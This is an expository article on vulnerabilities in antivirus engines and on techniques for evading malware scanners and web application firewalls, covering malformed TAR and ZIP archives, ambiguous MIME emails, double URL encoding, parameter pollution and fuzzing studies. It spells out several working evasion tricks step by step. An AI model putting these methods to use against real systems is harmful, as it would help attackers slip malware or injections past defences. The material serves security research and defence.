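By 2015 Ormandy was auditing antivirus engines for Google. *Do we understand the risk vs. benefit trade-offs of security software?* (Ormandy, 2015) described a flaw in an ESET signature that used the engine's emulator. The signature ran a suspicious program for up to 80,000 simulated steps. It tracked the program's stack, the area of memory that holds temporary values, by keeping a small copy with room for ten values.

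The signature checked the program's stack position in the copy whenever the program added or removed a value, but not when the program changed the position by ordinary arithmetic. So the simulated program could move the position outside the copy, then read and change the engine's real memory. The flaw affected every supported version of ESET's products, and Ormandy found it and built a working attack in only a few days.

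ESET released a fix three days after Google notified it. ESET also stressed, correctly, that the flaw was in a routine for one malware family and not in the core emulator. That gave customers little protection, because the routine ran on any file with certain features, which an attacker could easily add.

Ormandy next examined Kaspersky's engine by fuzzing it and reviewing its design, and sent the company dozens of reports. They covered several unpacking routines and various parsers, including those for Android programs and Windows help files. Kaspersky had not enabled the compiler's check value, which Microsoft's compiler had offered since 2002. It had enabled ASLR, but some of the engine's memory still had predictable addresses.

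In SecurityWeek's *Security Software Increases Exposure to Attacks*, Kaspersky said that customers had received the first fix within 24 hours and that it had since enabled the check value for the code that unpacks containers. It also pointed to the computing power behind Google's work. An ordinary attacker might have found fewer flaws, but Koret had found many with ten nodes.

The 2016 Symantec audit found a more basic failure, which was that the company had not updated two open-source libraries in its engine for at least seven years. The engine used code from these libraries to unpack archives. During that time, other people had published dozens of flaws in the libraries that also affected Symantec, some with working attacks. An attacker who noticed how old the libraries were could use these published flaws without having to find a new one.

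Ormandy found another flaw in Symantec's code for PowerPoint files, and his demonstration worked every time against the default configuration. The test file initially crashed the engine only when the administrator had chosen the most aggressive detection setting. But the default setting switched to aggressive checks automatically for certain unusual files, so an attacker could turn on the vulnerable code by making the file look more suspicious.

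### Microsoft's engine from 2017 to 2026

Microsoft's engine had once seemed to be an exception. *Antivirus fail*, a post on a Microsoft staff blog responding to n.runs' claims, said that the engine met "the highest secure coding standards". It recalled only about two flaws in the engine's parser and all but guaranteed that the engine was the least dangerous to run. It added that the engine, unlike most of its competitors, used modern compiler defences. Later audits of those competitors support at least this part of the comparison.

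In 2017 Ormandy and four colleagues at Google examined the engine. *Project Zero vs Malware Protection Service* (Pwnie Awards, 2017), a nomination for a security prize, summarises the results. The researchers found critical takeover flaws in the parsing of Windows programs and in the emulator, and several serious ones in the engine's JavaScript interpreter. The nomination lists five CVE numbers, which identify vulnerabilities in a public catalogue.

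Microsoft's engine contained an interpreter to run untrusted scripts during a scan. An attacker who sent a Windows user a malicious script could therefore get the engine to run it before the user opened anything.

Running the script is safe only if it cannot affect anything outside the interpreter, which is hard to guarantee. A script gives an attacker more flexibility than a picture or an archive, which only supplies data that the parser may mishandle, because a script can make calculations and choose its next step based on the results. Koret had already noted that the emulators in antivirus engines give attackers this kind of flexibility.

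Browsers have the same problem because they run scripts from any website, so major browsers confine the scripts in a sandbox. Microsoft's engine had no sandbox at the time. It ran with system privileges and parsed every file written to the disk, so a flaw in the interpreter could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

The blog post's count of two flaws was probably a poor guide to the security of Microsoft's engine, because few outsiders had been able to test it thoroughly. Koret had concentrated on engines with a Linux version, which Microsoft's lacked. Ormandy adapted Microsoft's engine to run on Linux before the group found flaws in it.

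In 2026 Microsoft patched three more flaws that could let a file run code in the engine:

| | CVE-2026-45584 | CVE-2026-55011 | CVE-2026-55012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 19 May | 14 July | 14 July |
| Error | writing past the end of reserved memory | integer underflow | integer overflow |
| Severity score (out of 10) | 8.1 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Microsoft's rating | critical | critical | critical |
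| Credited finder | Haowei Yan, Dawnslab (JD.com) | anonymous | anonymous |

According to Microsoft (2026), an attacker exploiting the May flaw would first have to prepare the target's environment, and would also have to persuade a user to take several actions that end with Defender scanning a malicious file from quarantine. The advisory is inconsistent, because its severity score assumes that the user does not have to do anything.

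The July flaws require less preparation, but they too depend on the user. As an example of such an attack, Microsoft described a victim who downloads and opens a crafted file from a website. NCSC (2026), an advisory from the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, gives the same condition for the Defender flaws that Microsoft fixed that month. (A few days earlier, as Paganini (2026), in *Microsoft fixed Defender flaw RoguePlanet (CVE-2026-50656)*, reported, Microsoft had also fixed a flaw in the engine that let someone already on the machine gain higher privileges.)

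Microsoft knew of no attacks using the May flaw or CVE-2026-55012 when it published its advisories, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-55011* (2026) lists Microsoft's assessment of that flaw as "not exploited". The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation in the catalogue entries for the May flaw (GCVE, *Microsoft Defender Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, 2026) and CVE-2026-55011 (MITRE, *Microsoft Defender Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, 2026). CISA made both assessments within about a day of publication, so they provide little evidence about whether the flaws were exploited later.

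It is not known whether AI tools helped find any of the three flaws. The advisories credit people without describing their methods, and two of the credits are anonymous.

In 2017 a malicious file only had to reach the disk, whereas all three attacks in 2026 need some action by the user. Microsoft may have made the engine harder to attack, but three flaws are too few to show a trend. Wheeler and Mehta warned about the same kinds of errors, integer wraparound and unchecked lengths, in 2005.

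### Patches, attacks and comparisons

Vendors often responded to these audits with a quick patch and a statement that they knew of no attacks. Antivirus software is well placed to deliver patches. Microsoft normally updates its engine about once a month and its malware definitions three times a day, usually without any action by the customer. Other products are slower to fix. In 2016 administrators had to update some of Symantec's products by hand, and Sophos licensed its engine to makers of routers and other network devices, which people may rarely update.

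The absence of known attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attacker who takes over an antivirus engine controls the program that would normally raise the alarm. Ormandy noted that a victim of the ESET flaw would probably not notice anything, because the engine routinely reads files and recovered smoothly after the attack.

Some evidence suggests that attackers are interested in these flaws. In the Kaspersky report, Ormandy pointed to a price list, published by WikiLeaks, that offered antivirus exploits for sale. Neither a price list nor an audit shows how many people bought the exploits or what they did with them.

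We also cannot tell from these audits whether antivirus engines have more flaws than other software. Koret said that the engines were as vulnerable as any other application, but gave no figures for other applications. A fair comparison would require auditing, say, ten antivirus engines and ten PDF readers with equal effort, and accounting for how much code each contains. None of these auditors made this comparison, and people who find no flaws in a product seldom present that result.

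Vulnerability scanners, which probe other machines for known weaknesses, have similar flaws. Valenza, Costa and Armando (2020) attacked them through the responses of the machines being scanned. A scanner has to parse whatever a hostile server sends back, much as a mail gateway has to parse an attachment.

Even if antivirus engines have no more flaws than other programs, each flaw can do more damage because the engines run with high privileges. An attacker who exploits a PDF reader usually gets only the user's rights, and may also have to escape a sandbox.

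## Experiments: files and emails that scanners misread

An attacker can get a known virus past a scanner without corrupting the scanner's memory if the scanner reads the file differently from the program that later opens it. Ptacek and Newsham demonstrated this for network packets in 1998, and Jana and Shmatikov demonstrated it for files in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (2012). They tried 45 attacks on 36 antivirus scanners, and every scanner failed against at least three.

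The attacks used five simple viruses, including EICAR, a harmless test file that antivirus products are designed to detect. None used encryption or any other disguise. An attack counted as a success if the scanner detected the virus in the original file but not in the altered one, and at least one ordinary program or the operating system still handled the altered file correctly.

### Wrong type or wrong structure

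Jana and Shmatikov divided their attacks into two classes. In the first, chameleon attacks, the scanner misidentifies a file's type. ClamAV, for instance, assigned a type based on the first known pattern that matched the file's opening bytes. A TAR archive, a common format on Linux, opens with the name of the first file inside it. If that file is named `[aliases].com`, the archive starts with the same nine characters as a settings file for the chat program mIRC. ClamAV therefore treated the archive as a settings file, did not unpack it and missed the virus.

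ClamAV also skipped video files, because no major virus infected them. Jana and Shmatikov put the four bytes that mark an MPEG video in front of an infected archive in Microsoft's CAB format. ClamAV did not scan the file, while the unpacking program ignored the extra bytes and extracted the virus. Gmail now identifies file types with a machine-learned model, which Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues attacked in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025).

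Werewolf attacks exploit differences in how the scanner and the application parse a file. The scanner may identify the file's type correctly but misread its structure.

### An archive with two readings

The most successful werewolf attack used a TAR archive with two files, a clean one followed by an infected one. Each file in a TAR archive has a 512-byte header. One field gives the file's length, which programs use to find the next header, and another holds a checksum of the header. The attacker increased the length in the first header but left the old checksum in place, so the checksum no longer matched the header.

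With invented numbers, and ignoring the padding in real archives, the result looks like this:

| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–511 | header of the clean file, with its length changed from 512 to 768 |
| 512–1,023 | the clean file |
| 1,024–1,535 | header of the infected file |
| 1,536 onwards | the infected file |

The scanner uses the stated length without checking it. It starts at byte 512, skips 768 bytes and looks for the next header at byte 1,280, which is in the middle of the real header. It finds nothing it recognises there and reports no virus.

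The Linux program `tar` calculates the checksum of the first header, finds that the stored value is wrong, prints a warning and ignores that header, including the false length. It then searches for `ustar`, a marker in every header, finds the second header at byte 1,024 and extracts the infected file.

The attacker changed one number in the header of the clean file and left every byte of the virus as it was. A scanner's signature would still match the virus if the scanner searched the right place, but 35 of the 36 scanners missed it.

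It was sensible for the scanners to ignore the checksum, since a damaged archive can contain a virus just as an intact one can. But despite being more tolerant than `tar`, they missed content that `tar` found, because the checksum error made `tar` look for the next file in a different way.

### The spread across 36 scanners

Jana and Shmatikov found some of the attacks by hand and others by differential fuzzing, which gives two programs many altered inputs and looks for differences in their behavior. Their fuzzer started with a clean file and an infected file in the same format. It changed one header field of the clean file, usually by adding 1, and checked that the application still accepted the file. If so, it made the same change to the infected file and sent it to the scanners. Any scanner that no longer detected the virus had parsed the field differently from the application.

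This simple procedure covered only three formats but found dozens of parsing errors in 21 scanners. It could not easily find attacks that depend on several fields at once, such as the TAR example.

The attacks varied widely in how many scanners they fooled:

| Attack | Scanners fooled, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| TAR archive whose length field points into the next header | 35 |
| RAR archive whose first two bytes mark a Windows program | 33 |
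| TAR archive with a length far greater than the whole file | 29 |
| Compressed TAR archive with the virus split between two streams | 20 |
| TAR archive with an infected ZIP archive attached to its end | 20 |
| Linux program with the wrong byte order in its header | 12 |
| TAR archive disguised as mIRC settings | 2 |
| Word document disguised as a self-extracting archive | 1 |

(The paper's text says that no scanner detected the virus in the RAR archive, but its list of affected products has 33 entries.)

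Only five of the 45 attacks evaded more than half of the scanners, and most evaded five or fewer. G Data and two versions of Avast each missed three attacks. eSafe missed 22, the most of any product, but it was the only one that detected the TAR attack in the example. A company could therefore stop many of these attacks by running several scanners, although an attacker can sometimes combine several tricks in one file.

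Knowing which scanner a target uses helps an attacker but may not be necessary. Jana and Shmatikov sent their files through Gmail without knowing which scanner it used, and three of the attacks got past it.

The figures for the 36 scanners come from VirusTotal, a website that runs many antivirus engines on any file a visitor uploads. VirusTotal used the engines' command-line versions with all detection methods switched on, which Jana and Shmatikov considered a fair model of a scanner on a mail gateway. They repeated the attacks on installed products where they could. But an installed product can scan the contents of an archive again after the user unpacks it. ClamAV's on-access scanner caught a virus once it had been extracted from a malformed archive, but missed an infected Word document in which one group of macros had an empty name. To find the virus in the Word document, the scanner still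 had to parse the malformed file.

### PDFs that hide what they do

A larger experiment on a single format found similar variation between products, though mostly for a different reason. In *Easy to Fool?*, Ehteshamifar, Gross and colleagues (2019) combined two well-known attacks on old versions of Adobe Reader with 19 evasion techniques to make 1,395 malicious PDFs. They checked in a sandbox that the attacks still worked, then submitted the files to 41 scanners. Of these, 36 examined the files without opening them, and five opened them in a PDF viewer or an emulator and monitored their behavior.

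Some scanners detected nearly all the files, while others detected fewer than 20%. Three combinations of techniques got at least one of the two attacks past all but two scanners. One combination hid the malicious script in a picture and ran it only after the user had scrolled and moved the mouse. However, four of the scanners flagged some documents only when they were disguised.

SAFE-PDF, an academic tool that analyses everything a document's script might do, resisted the evasions best. But it also flagged about 35% of the 81 harmless PDFs in the test, which would make it hard to use in an office.

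Most of these techniques either disguise a script or make it wait for signs of a human user. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about parsing discrepancies, and a scanner with a perfect PDF parser could still have failed it. The 41 scanners were not independent either. Twelve of them had exactly the same average result against the techniques that alter the document's contents, and Ehteshamifar and colleagues suspected that some shared an engine or copied one another's verdicts. They also warned that vendors may give VirusTotal a faster version of an engine than they sell, so the results are a poor basis for ranking products.

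### Emails and ZIP archives with more than one meaning

The MIME standard divides an email with attachments into parts, each with headers that describe its type and encoding. Andarzian's *Email smuggling with differential fuzzing of MiME parsers* gives an example of a part with two contradictory encoding headers. The mail program Evolution decodes the part as base64, a way of writing any file in letters and digits. The spam filter SpamAssassin and the mail server Postfix treat it as plain text. A filter that does this scans meaningless text instead of the attachment the recipient sees.

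In *Inbox Invasion*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched systematically for such ambiguities. They tested the attachment scanners of 16 email systems, including Gmail and iCloud, against seven mail programs, including Outlook and Thunderbird. They found 19 new ways to evade detection and reported that every system and mail program was affected. Because the targets included services that people use every day, this result doesn't depend on how VirusTotal configures its engines.

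Criminals had already used this kind of trick. The security company Certego (2016) described a malicious email whose attachment came after the marker that closes the message. Many of the libraries that spam and virus filters use to extract attachments stopped at the marker, but Outlook and Thunderbird read past it and showed the attachment to the user.

ZIP archives offer similar opportunities. The format stores each file's name in two places, so two programs can report different names for the same file, as CrowdStrike's *Preventing Exploitation of the ZIP File Format* explains. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 ZIP parsers written in 19 programming languages. Its fuzzer altered archives, gave them to all 50 parsers and compared the extracted files. The discrepancies fell into 14 types, ten of them new.

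You et al. then built sample archives for each type and tried them on every pair of parsers. Of the 1,225 pairs, 1,221 disagreed about at least one type. An attacker who knows which two parsers a company uses can therefore almost always find an archive that they read differently. The samples were designed to cause disagreement, so the result does not show that parsers often disagree about ordinary archives. Some of the archives got past email gateways, and others changed what an office document appeared to contain.

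Gmail and two other mail providers paid rewards for the findings, and the developers of the Go language, LibreOffice and Spring Boot issued CVE numbers. Vendors usually fix such flaws after a report, so the attacks in these studies may no longer work. But researchers found the ten new types after years of published work on ZIP, which suggests that even as known discrepancies are fixed, others can remain for years. Researchers are also testing newer targets. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) used differential fuzzing on programs that read pickle, Python's format for saved objects, which scanners check for malicious content.

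A high evasion rate can also overstate the threat. In 2026 a researcher published Zombie ZIP, a malformed archive whose header falsely states that the contents are uncompressed. According to Malwarebytes' *Zombie ZIP method can fool antivirus during the first scan* (2026), about 60 of 63 antivirus engines still missed malware in such an archive a week later. Ordinary unpacking programs cannot open the archive properly either, so the attacker needs a special program on the victim's computer to extract the malware. Several researchers disputed whether this was a vulnerability. By Jana and Shmatikov's criterion, the attack would have failed, because no ordinary application reads the file.

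### Tolerant parsing or strict rejection

To avoid parsing discrepancies, a mail gateway would have to copy the behaviour of every program that might open a file. Jana and Shmatikov gave three Linux programs the TAR archive whose stated length was far too large. GNU `tar` extracted the file with a warning, and 7-Zip could not extract it. File Roller also failed, even though it uses GNU `tar`, because it treated the warning as an error. A program's behaviour can also change between versions, and the gateway's operator may not know which programs the recipients use.

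Each extra way of reading a file needs more code. Vendors can add a virus signature without changing the engine, but somebody has to write a parser by hand and revise it whenever the application changes. Koret, Ormandy and others found memory corruption in this kind of code. A vendor that makes its engine more tolerant to prevent evasion therefore enlarges the attack surface and may increase the risk of takeover. None of these experiments measured that increase.

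Scanners could use simpler parsers if they rejected every file that breaks the rules of its format, but many legitimate files break those rules. Jana and Shmatikov cite a finding that up to 68% of Windows programs in circulation deviate from the official format, and note that PDF has no agreed definition of a valid file. Users expect such files to work, so applications accept or repair them, and attackers exploit this. In *The Mimic Octopus*, Gazick (2025) studied phishing emails with deliberately damaged documents and archives, which Word, Adobe Reader and WinRAR can repair after the scanner has failed to read them.

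Sharing a parser with the application can help a scanner. ClamAV decompressed GZIP files with a library closely related to the `gzip` program, and it resisted two GZIP attacks, one that fooled 20 other scanners and one that fooled eight. But a shared library matches only the applications that use it, and the scanner inherits the library's flaws, as Symantec's engine did.

*Defensive Handling of MIME Parsing Ambiguities in Email Delivery* (Chen, 2026), a draft for the internet's main standards body, recommends that an email gateway parse each message twice, once strictly and once as common mail programs do. The gateway would scan every attachment that either method finds, and normally quarantine the message if the results differ. Chen acknowledges that the extra work makes the gateway easier to overload, so the draft requires limits on size, nesting and time. The gateway must not deliver a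 message that exceeds them. This prevents attackers from using oversized or complex messages to avoid scanning, but it also holds up some legitimate mail.

Strict rejection is easier for an organisation that can tell senders how to make their files. Alpha-Omega (2025) reports that PyPI, the public index of Python packages, has begun to refuse ambiguous ZIP files. A developer whose package PyPI rejects can rebuild it with a better tool, but a company that receives a malformed invoice from a customer usually has to find some way to open it.

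## Experiments: encoding tricks against web application firewalls

A filter and the program behind it can interpret the same web request differently, just as they can with an archive. One of the simplest examples is a flaw that Microsoft fixed in its IIS web server in 2001. The filter and the server were parts of the same program, yet they used different versions of the same file name.

### One string decoded twice

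Web addresses cannot contain certain characters, such as spaces, so browsers write these as a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits. `%20` stands for a space and `%5c` for a backslash. A sender can write any character this way, including the percent sign, which becomes `%25`. The server decodes the address before it looks for the file.

IIS let visitors run programs stored in certain folders. To keep visitors inside those folders, it rejected file names containing `..\`, which on Windows means "go up one folder". As CERT Coordination Center's *IIS decodes filenames superfluously after applying security checks* (2001) explains, IIS decoded the name, checked the result and then decoded it again by mistake. NSFOCUS's *Microsoft IIS CGI Filename Decode Error Vulnerability* (2001), the advisory from the company that found the flaw, shows how an attacker could use this:

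| Stage | String |
|---|---|
| The attacker sends | `..%255c` |
| The filter checks, after one decoding | `..%5c` |
| The server uses, after two decodings | `..\` |

The first decoding turns `%25` into a percent sign, which leaves `%5c`. The filter finds no backslash and accepts the name. The second decoding turns `%5c` into a backslash, and the path now leads outside the permitted folder. An attacker could repeat the sequence to reach the Windows command program and run commands, though only with the rights of the account that IIS used for anonymous visitors.

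A filter that searched the raw request for `%255c` would have missed other spellings with the same effect that NSFOCUS listed, such as those that encode the 5 or the c instead of the percent sign. The check has to run after all the decoding, on the string that the server will use.

Microsoft released a patch seven weeks after NSFOCUS reported the flaw. CERT urged administrators to install it quickly because the flaw was very similar to an earlier one that attackers had widely exploited.

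Microsoft could fix the order of the steps because it controlled both. A WAF vendor does not control the application and often does not know how many times it decodes its input. If the WAF decodes once and the application twice, the same trick works again. Bod still included double encoding in a 2026 guide for penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems.

### Other spellings of the same request

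The earliest tricks rewrote an address in a form that the server would still accept. *A look at whisker's anti-IDS tactics* (1999), by a programmer known as Rain Forest Puppy, describes whisker, a tool that searched web servers for vulnerable scripts. Intrusion detection systems looked for the addresses of those scripts in requests, so whisker disguised the addresses. It could replace letters with percent codes, use capitals or backslashes on Windows servers, or insert `/./`, which means "this same folder" and so leads to the same file.

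By then percent codes alone were nearly useless, because every worthwhile detection system decoded them. But when whisker combined them with `/./`, none of the eight leading systems detected its scans. Many vendors fixed this after whisker came out.

Some of whisker's other tricks exploited shortcuts that detection systems took to save time. For example, a system that looked only for file names could stop reading at a question mark, which separates the file name from the parameters. Whisker wrote a question mark as `%3f` in the middle of the path. A system that decoded the whole address first would stop there, but the server separated the parts before decoding them and so read the full path. IIS had made the opposite mistake by checking the name before it finished decoding.

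Other systems read only the beginning of each request, so whisker put one or two thousand random characters in front of the part that mattered. Bod describes the same trick against current WAFs, whose default limits on the request body range from 8 KB for Google's to 1 GB for one of Radware's. The trick fails if the application itself rejects large requests.

An attacker can also change the character set, the table that assigns a number to each letter. According to Bod, Soroush Dalili showed in 2017 that IIS would accept a form written in IBM037, an IBM mainframe character set in which "shoes" becomes `%A2%88%96%85%A2`. A filter whose patterns assume UTF-8, the usual character set on the web, finds no match, and IIS then converts the text back. WAFs can block this trick by refusing unusual character sets, as the OWASP Core Rule Set now tries to do.

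### Repeated parameters

A request can contain the same parameter more than once, as in `colour=red&colour=blue`. Web platforms handle this differently:

| Platform | What the application receives |
|---|---|
| PHP | `blue` |
| Flask (Python) | `red` |
| ASP.NET | `red,blue` |
| Go | a list containing `red` and `blue` |

Luca Carettoni and Stefano di Paola presented attacks based on these differences at a conference in Poland in May 2009. Minded Security's *Http Parameter Pollution a new web attack category* (2009), di Paola's announcement of the work, says that the attacks can bypass WAF rules. The attacker splits an SQL injection between several parameters with the same name. The WAF checks each value separately and none matches a rule, but ASP.NET joins the values with commas into one string that contains the whole attack. The attacker only has to write the pieces so that the commas don't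 break the SQL.

A month later Kuppan (2009) reported that this worked against the ModSecurity Core Rules, the predecessor of the OWASP Core Rule Set, when they protected ASP or ASP.NET applications. There is no simple fix on the server side, because joining the values is intended behaviour and some applications may rely on it. A WAF could join the values itself before checking them, but this would require identifying the platform behind it. Bod still lists the technique.

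### Tricks that leave the attack unchanged

Black Hat's *Confessions of a WAF Developer* (2012), the summary of a talk by ModSecurity's designer, Ivan Ristić, describes what he called protocol-level evasion. Most evasions disguise the text of the attack, but an attacker can instead alter the parts of the request that tell a program how to read it. The WAF then misreads the whole request, so the method works with any type of attack.

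The summary warns that virtual patches are especially vulnerable. A virtual patch is a WAF rule that blocks attacks on a known flaw in an application until its developers fix it. Suppose a page has a flaw in its `id` field, and the WAF allows only digits there. Even a rule this strict works only if the WAF can find the field. An attacker might label the request body as an unfamiliar variant of JSON. If the WAF does not recognise the label, it finds no `id` field to check. Some applications accept any label that ends in "json", so they read the field as usual and pass the attack to the database.

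Attackers can also use obsolete standards to get past a WAF. In December 2024 the security company PortSwigger published research on an old cookie standard that some servers still support. According to Bod, these servers switch to the old rules when the sender requests them, and those rules allow characters to be written as numeric codes. A WAF that supports only the current rules does not decode these codes.

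### Database syntax that filters did not know

A WAF can also read the request correctly but fail to recognise the attack. In 2022 researchers at the security company Claroty found that WAFs from Amazon, Cloudflare, F5, Imperva and Palo Alto Networks did not recognise JSON expressions inside SQL commands, which the major databases had supported for years. When the researchers added a JSON expression to an ordinary SQL injection, the WAFs no longer treated the text as SQL, but the databases still ran it.

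All five vendors added support for the syntax after Claroty told them. The missing support was much easier to fix than the problem of repeated parameters, because a rule that recognises JSON in SQL works whatever application is behind the WAF. But vendors have to keep up with every feature that database developers add, much as antivirus vendors have to keep up with new file formats.

### A search across 14 firewalls

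Researchers found most of these tricks by hand. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Wall from Bottom*, automated the search for protocol-level evasions with a fuzzer called WAFManis. It works in five steps:

1. It builds valid requests from the grammar in the internet standards and puts a known attack in each one.
2. It duplicates or deletes parts of the request, or adds, deletes or encodes single bytes, but leaves the attack unchanged.
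3. It sends the result through a WAF. A program behind the WAF records exactly what arrives, since some WAFs modify requests before passing them on.
4. It sends the recorded request to a web application, which returns the parameters it found. If the attack is among them, the evasion worked.
5. It removes one altered part at a time and repeats the test, so that only the changes that matter remain.

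Fuzzers usually work better if they can track which parts of a program each input reaches, but the code of commercial WAFs is not public. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked which parts each request reached in open-source programs that parse web requests. They assumed that a request that reaches an unusual part of one parser is more likely to expose a difference in another.

The researchers tested eight commercial and six open-source WAFs with 20 popular web frameworks, the libraries developers use to build applications. The fuzzer found 311 evasions, and every WAF and framework was affected by at least one.

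Wang and colleagues identified three causes. The first is confusion about the type of data. If a request has two headers that declare different types, ModSecurity uses the first and Flask uses the last. The second is malformed input that the application accepts but the WAF cannot parse. The third is a difference in which standards the two programs support. For example, the Django framework decoded forms declared as UTF-7, an old character set, although the standard for such forms has no character-set option. Microsoft's Azure WAF ignored the option and checked the text without decoding it. Django's developers fixed this mismatch by removing the feature in version 5.0.

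According to Black Hat's summary of the 2024 talk, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, ModSecurity and the security teams for Go and PHP responded with acknowledgements and rewards.

### WAFFLED

In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) examined the request body more closely, concentrating on JSON, XML and multipart/form-data, the format web forms use to upload files. In a multipart request, the sender chooses a marker called the boundary, declares it in a header and puts it between the parts of the body.

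In one of their examples, a request declares two boundaries. The first is a decoy, and the second is real but split into numbered pieces, which an internet standard allows. The WAF looks for the decoy in the body, does not find it and misses the attack. The framework joins the pieces, finds the real boundary and extracts the field that contains the attack.

The fuzzer started with valid requests that contained a simple attack, such as a script or an SQL injection. Akhavani and colleagues had confirmed that every WAF blocked these attacks in their original form. The fuzzer then altered the requests but left the attacks unchanged, for example by inserting a zero byte into a field name, removing a line break or moving an XML value outside its tag. The experiment covered seven frameworks and five WAFs, mostly with default settings: ModSecurity and those of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare.

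A bypass counted only if the request got through the WAF and the framework then extracted the attack. Akhavani and colleagues also removed alterations that did not contribute to the result. This left 1,207 unique bypasses:

| Format | Unique bypasses | Types of trick |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 557 | 5 |
| Multipart | 351 | 12 |
| XML | 299 | 7 |

The paper's abstract attributes these bypasses to all five WAFs, but its results include none for Amazon's, so they came from the other four. Akhavani and colleagues also wrote a program that rewrites or rejects ambiguous requests. Both that program and Amazon's result are evidence that a WAF can read these formats strictly enough to resist such tricks.

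Multipart tricks matter only if many pages accept multipart forms. Most forms use a simpler format, a list of names and values such as `email=ann@example.org`. To find out whether websites would accept either format, Akhavani and colleagues collected 100 "forgot password" pages from popular websites. They excluded about half, for example because the page was not in English or showed a puzzle. More than two-thirds of the remaining sites used the simple format, and only two used multipart. The researchers converted the simple requests to multipart and sent them again. More than 90% of the sites responded as they had to the original requests.

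The abstract describes this as over 90% of websites, but the test covered only about 35, all password-reset pages. The result still suggests that many sites accept a format their own pages never use, probably because the framework handles it automatically. An attacker could choose the format that the WAF parses worst. The researchers sent no attacks to these sites, so the figure does not show how many were vulnerable, or even how many had a WAF.

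Google rated the report high priority and paid a reward. ModSecurity acknowledged the bypasses, and Cloudflare said it was working on a fix. Microsoft replied that it was retiring the rules used in the test, version 3.0 of the OWASP Core Rule Set, and that the replacement rules dealt with the problem. Akhavani and colleagues had argued that the choice of rules made little difference, because the WAFs misread the requests before applying any. If Microsoft is right, some newer rules can at least detect that a request is malformed.

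### What a count of bypasses measures

The number of bypasses depends heavily on what the researchers count. Akhavani and colleagues reported 1,207 bypasses of 24 types, counting each combination of WAF and framework separately. Inserting two different bytes in the same place could also count as two bypasses. Wang and colleagues reported 311 bypasses across nearly three times as many WAFs, but the totals don't show which WAFs were safer because the two studies altered different parts of the request and removed duplicates differently.

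Many requests that get past a WAF are not attacks. WAFs often let through requests that they cannot parse, and the application may then reject them. Akhavani and colleagues therefore checked whether a framework could read their altered requests. They estimate that without this check, more than half of the requests would have looked like bypasses. Even with the check, their test shows only that the text of an attack reached the application, because the test applications recorded the text and did nothing else with it.

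Karakoc and Yilmaz (2026), in *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures*, provide a useful check on such figures. They generated 240,000 SQL injections, mostly with language models, and tested them on ten firewalls. Six of these were really two open-source engines, ModSecurity and Coraza, each running the Core Rule Set at three levels of strictness, which the project calls paranoia levels. The table shows the percentage of attacks that got through, first for a copy of the attack library in SQLMap, a standard testing tool, and then for the most successful of the seven generators:

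| Firewall | SQLMap's attacks (%) | Best generator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WAF-Brain (machine learning) | 38.18 | 92.49 |
| CNN-WAF (machine learning) | 50.72 | 80.48 |
| Cloudflare | 13.70 | 49.50 |
| Amazon | 14.96 | 33.00 |
| ModSecurity, level 1 | 12.94 | 16.26 |
| ModSecurity, level 2 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| ModSecurity, level 3 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Coraza, level 1 | 11.54 | 14.74 |
| Coraza, level 2 | 0.00 | 2.10 |
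| Coraza, level 3 | 0.00 | 2.08 |

The two machine-learning firewalls are research prototypes, so their poor results may not apply to commercial products. Amazon's WAF, which resisted every trick in WAFFLED, let through a third of the attacks from one generator. WAFFLED tested whether a WAF could parse a strange request that contained a familiar attack, while this study tested whether it could recognise an unfamiliar attack in an ordinary request.

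Karakoc and Yilmaz then examined by hand all 813 attacks from the best generator that had passed ModSecurity at level 1. They found that 11.2% were malformed. Another 29.3% were conditions that are always true, such as `1=1`, which they did not consider a real threat. Without these two groups, the bypass rate falls from 16.3% to about 9.7%. (Removing the always-true conditions may be too generous to the firewall, since attackers do use them, for instance to get past a login form.)

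Karakoc and Yilmaz report an average bypass rate of 22.73% for their best system, but this average includes the share of its attacks that ran successfully on a test database (64.20%), as if the database were an eleventh firewall. Across the ten actual firewalls, the average is 18.6%. That figure also depends on which firewalls the researchers chose, because three versions of the same engine count as three separate firewalls.

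The results changed even more when the researchers gave one generator eleven published attacks to build on. About 50% of its output then passed ModSecurity at level 1, while Coraza, running the same version of the rules at the same level, let through only 0.02%. The researchers do not explain the difference, but it shows that a company may learn little about its own firewall from a bypass rate for the rules alone. The study's language models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones might find more bypasses.

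A bypass count is therefore best read as evidence that bypasses exist and that a certain method can find them. It does not measure how many remain after vendors fix the reported ones, or how often criminals use them.

### A flaw in the Core Rule Set

In January 2026 the developers of the OWASP Core Rule Set disclosed that one of their default rules had never worked properly (OWASP CRS, *CVE-2026-21876 critical multipart charset bypass fixed in CRS 4.22.0 and 3.3.8*, 2026). Each part of a multipart request can declare its own character set. To prevent tricks with unusual character sets, the rule was supposed to allow four common ones and block all others.

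The rule went through the parts and copied each declared character set into a variable, overwriting the previous one. It checked the variable once, after going through all the parts, so it checked only the last character set declared. An attacker could therefore put an attack in UTF-7 in the first part and add a harmless second part in UTF-8.

In this case the WAF could divide the request into parts correctly and still check only one of them. ModSecurity's documentation describes how such two-step rules behave, so the engine was working as designed. The developers now store each character set in a separate variable and check them all. They also reviewed their other rules and did not find the same error.

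A researcher reported the flaw on 2 January, and the developers released the fix four days later. The fix took longer to reach some products that contain the rules. Tenable's *CVE-2026-21876* links to news reports, one dated 22 April, about patches for Progress's firewall products.

The developers gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, partly because it was easy to exploit and affected every installation with default settings. They had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. They also acknowledged that an attacker needs a second flaw, in the application, to do real damage.

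### The defenders' replies

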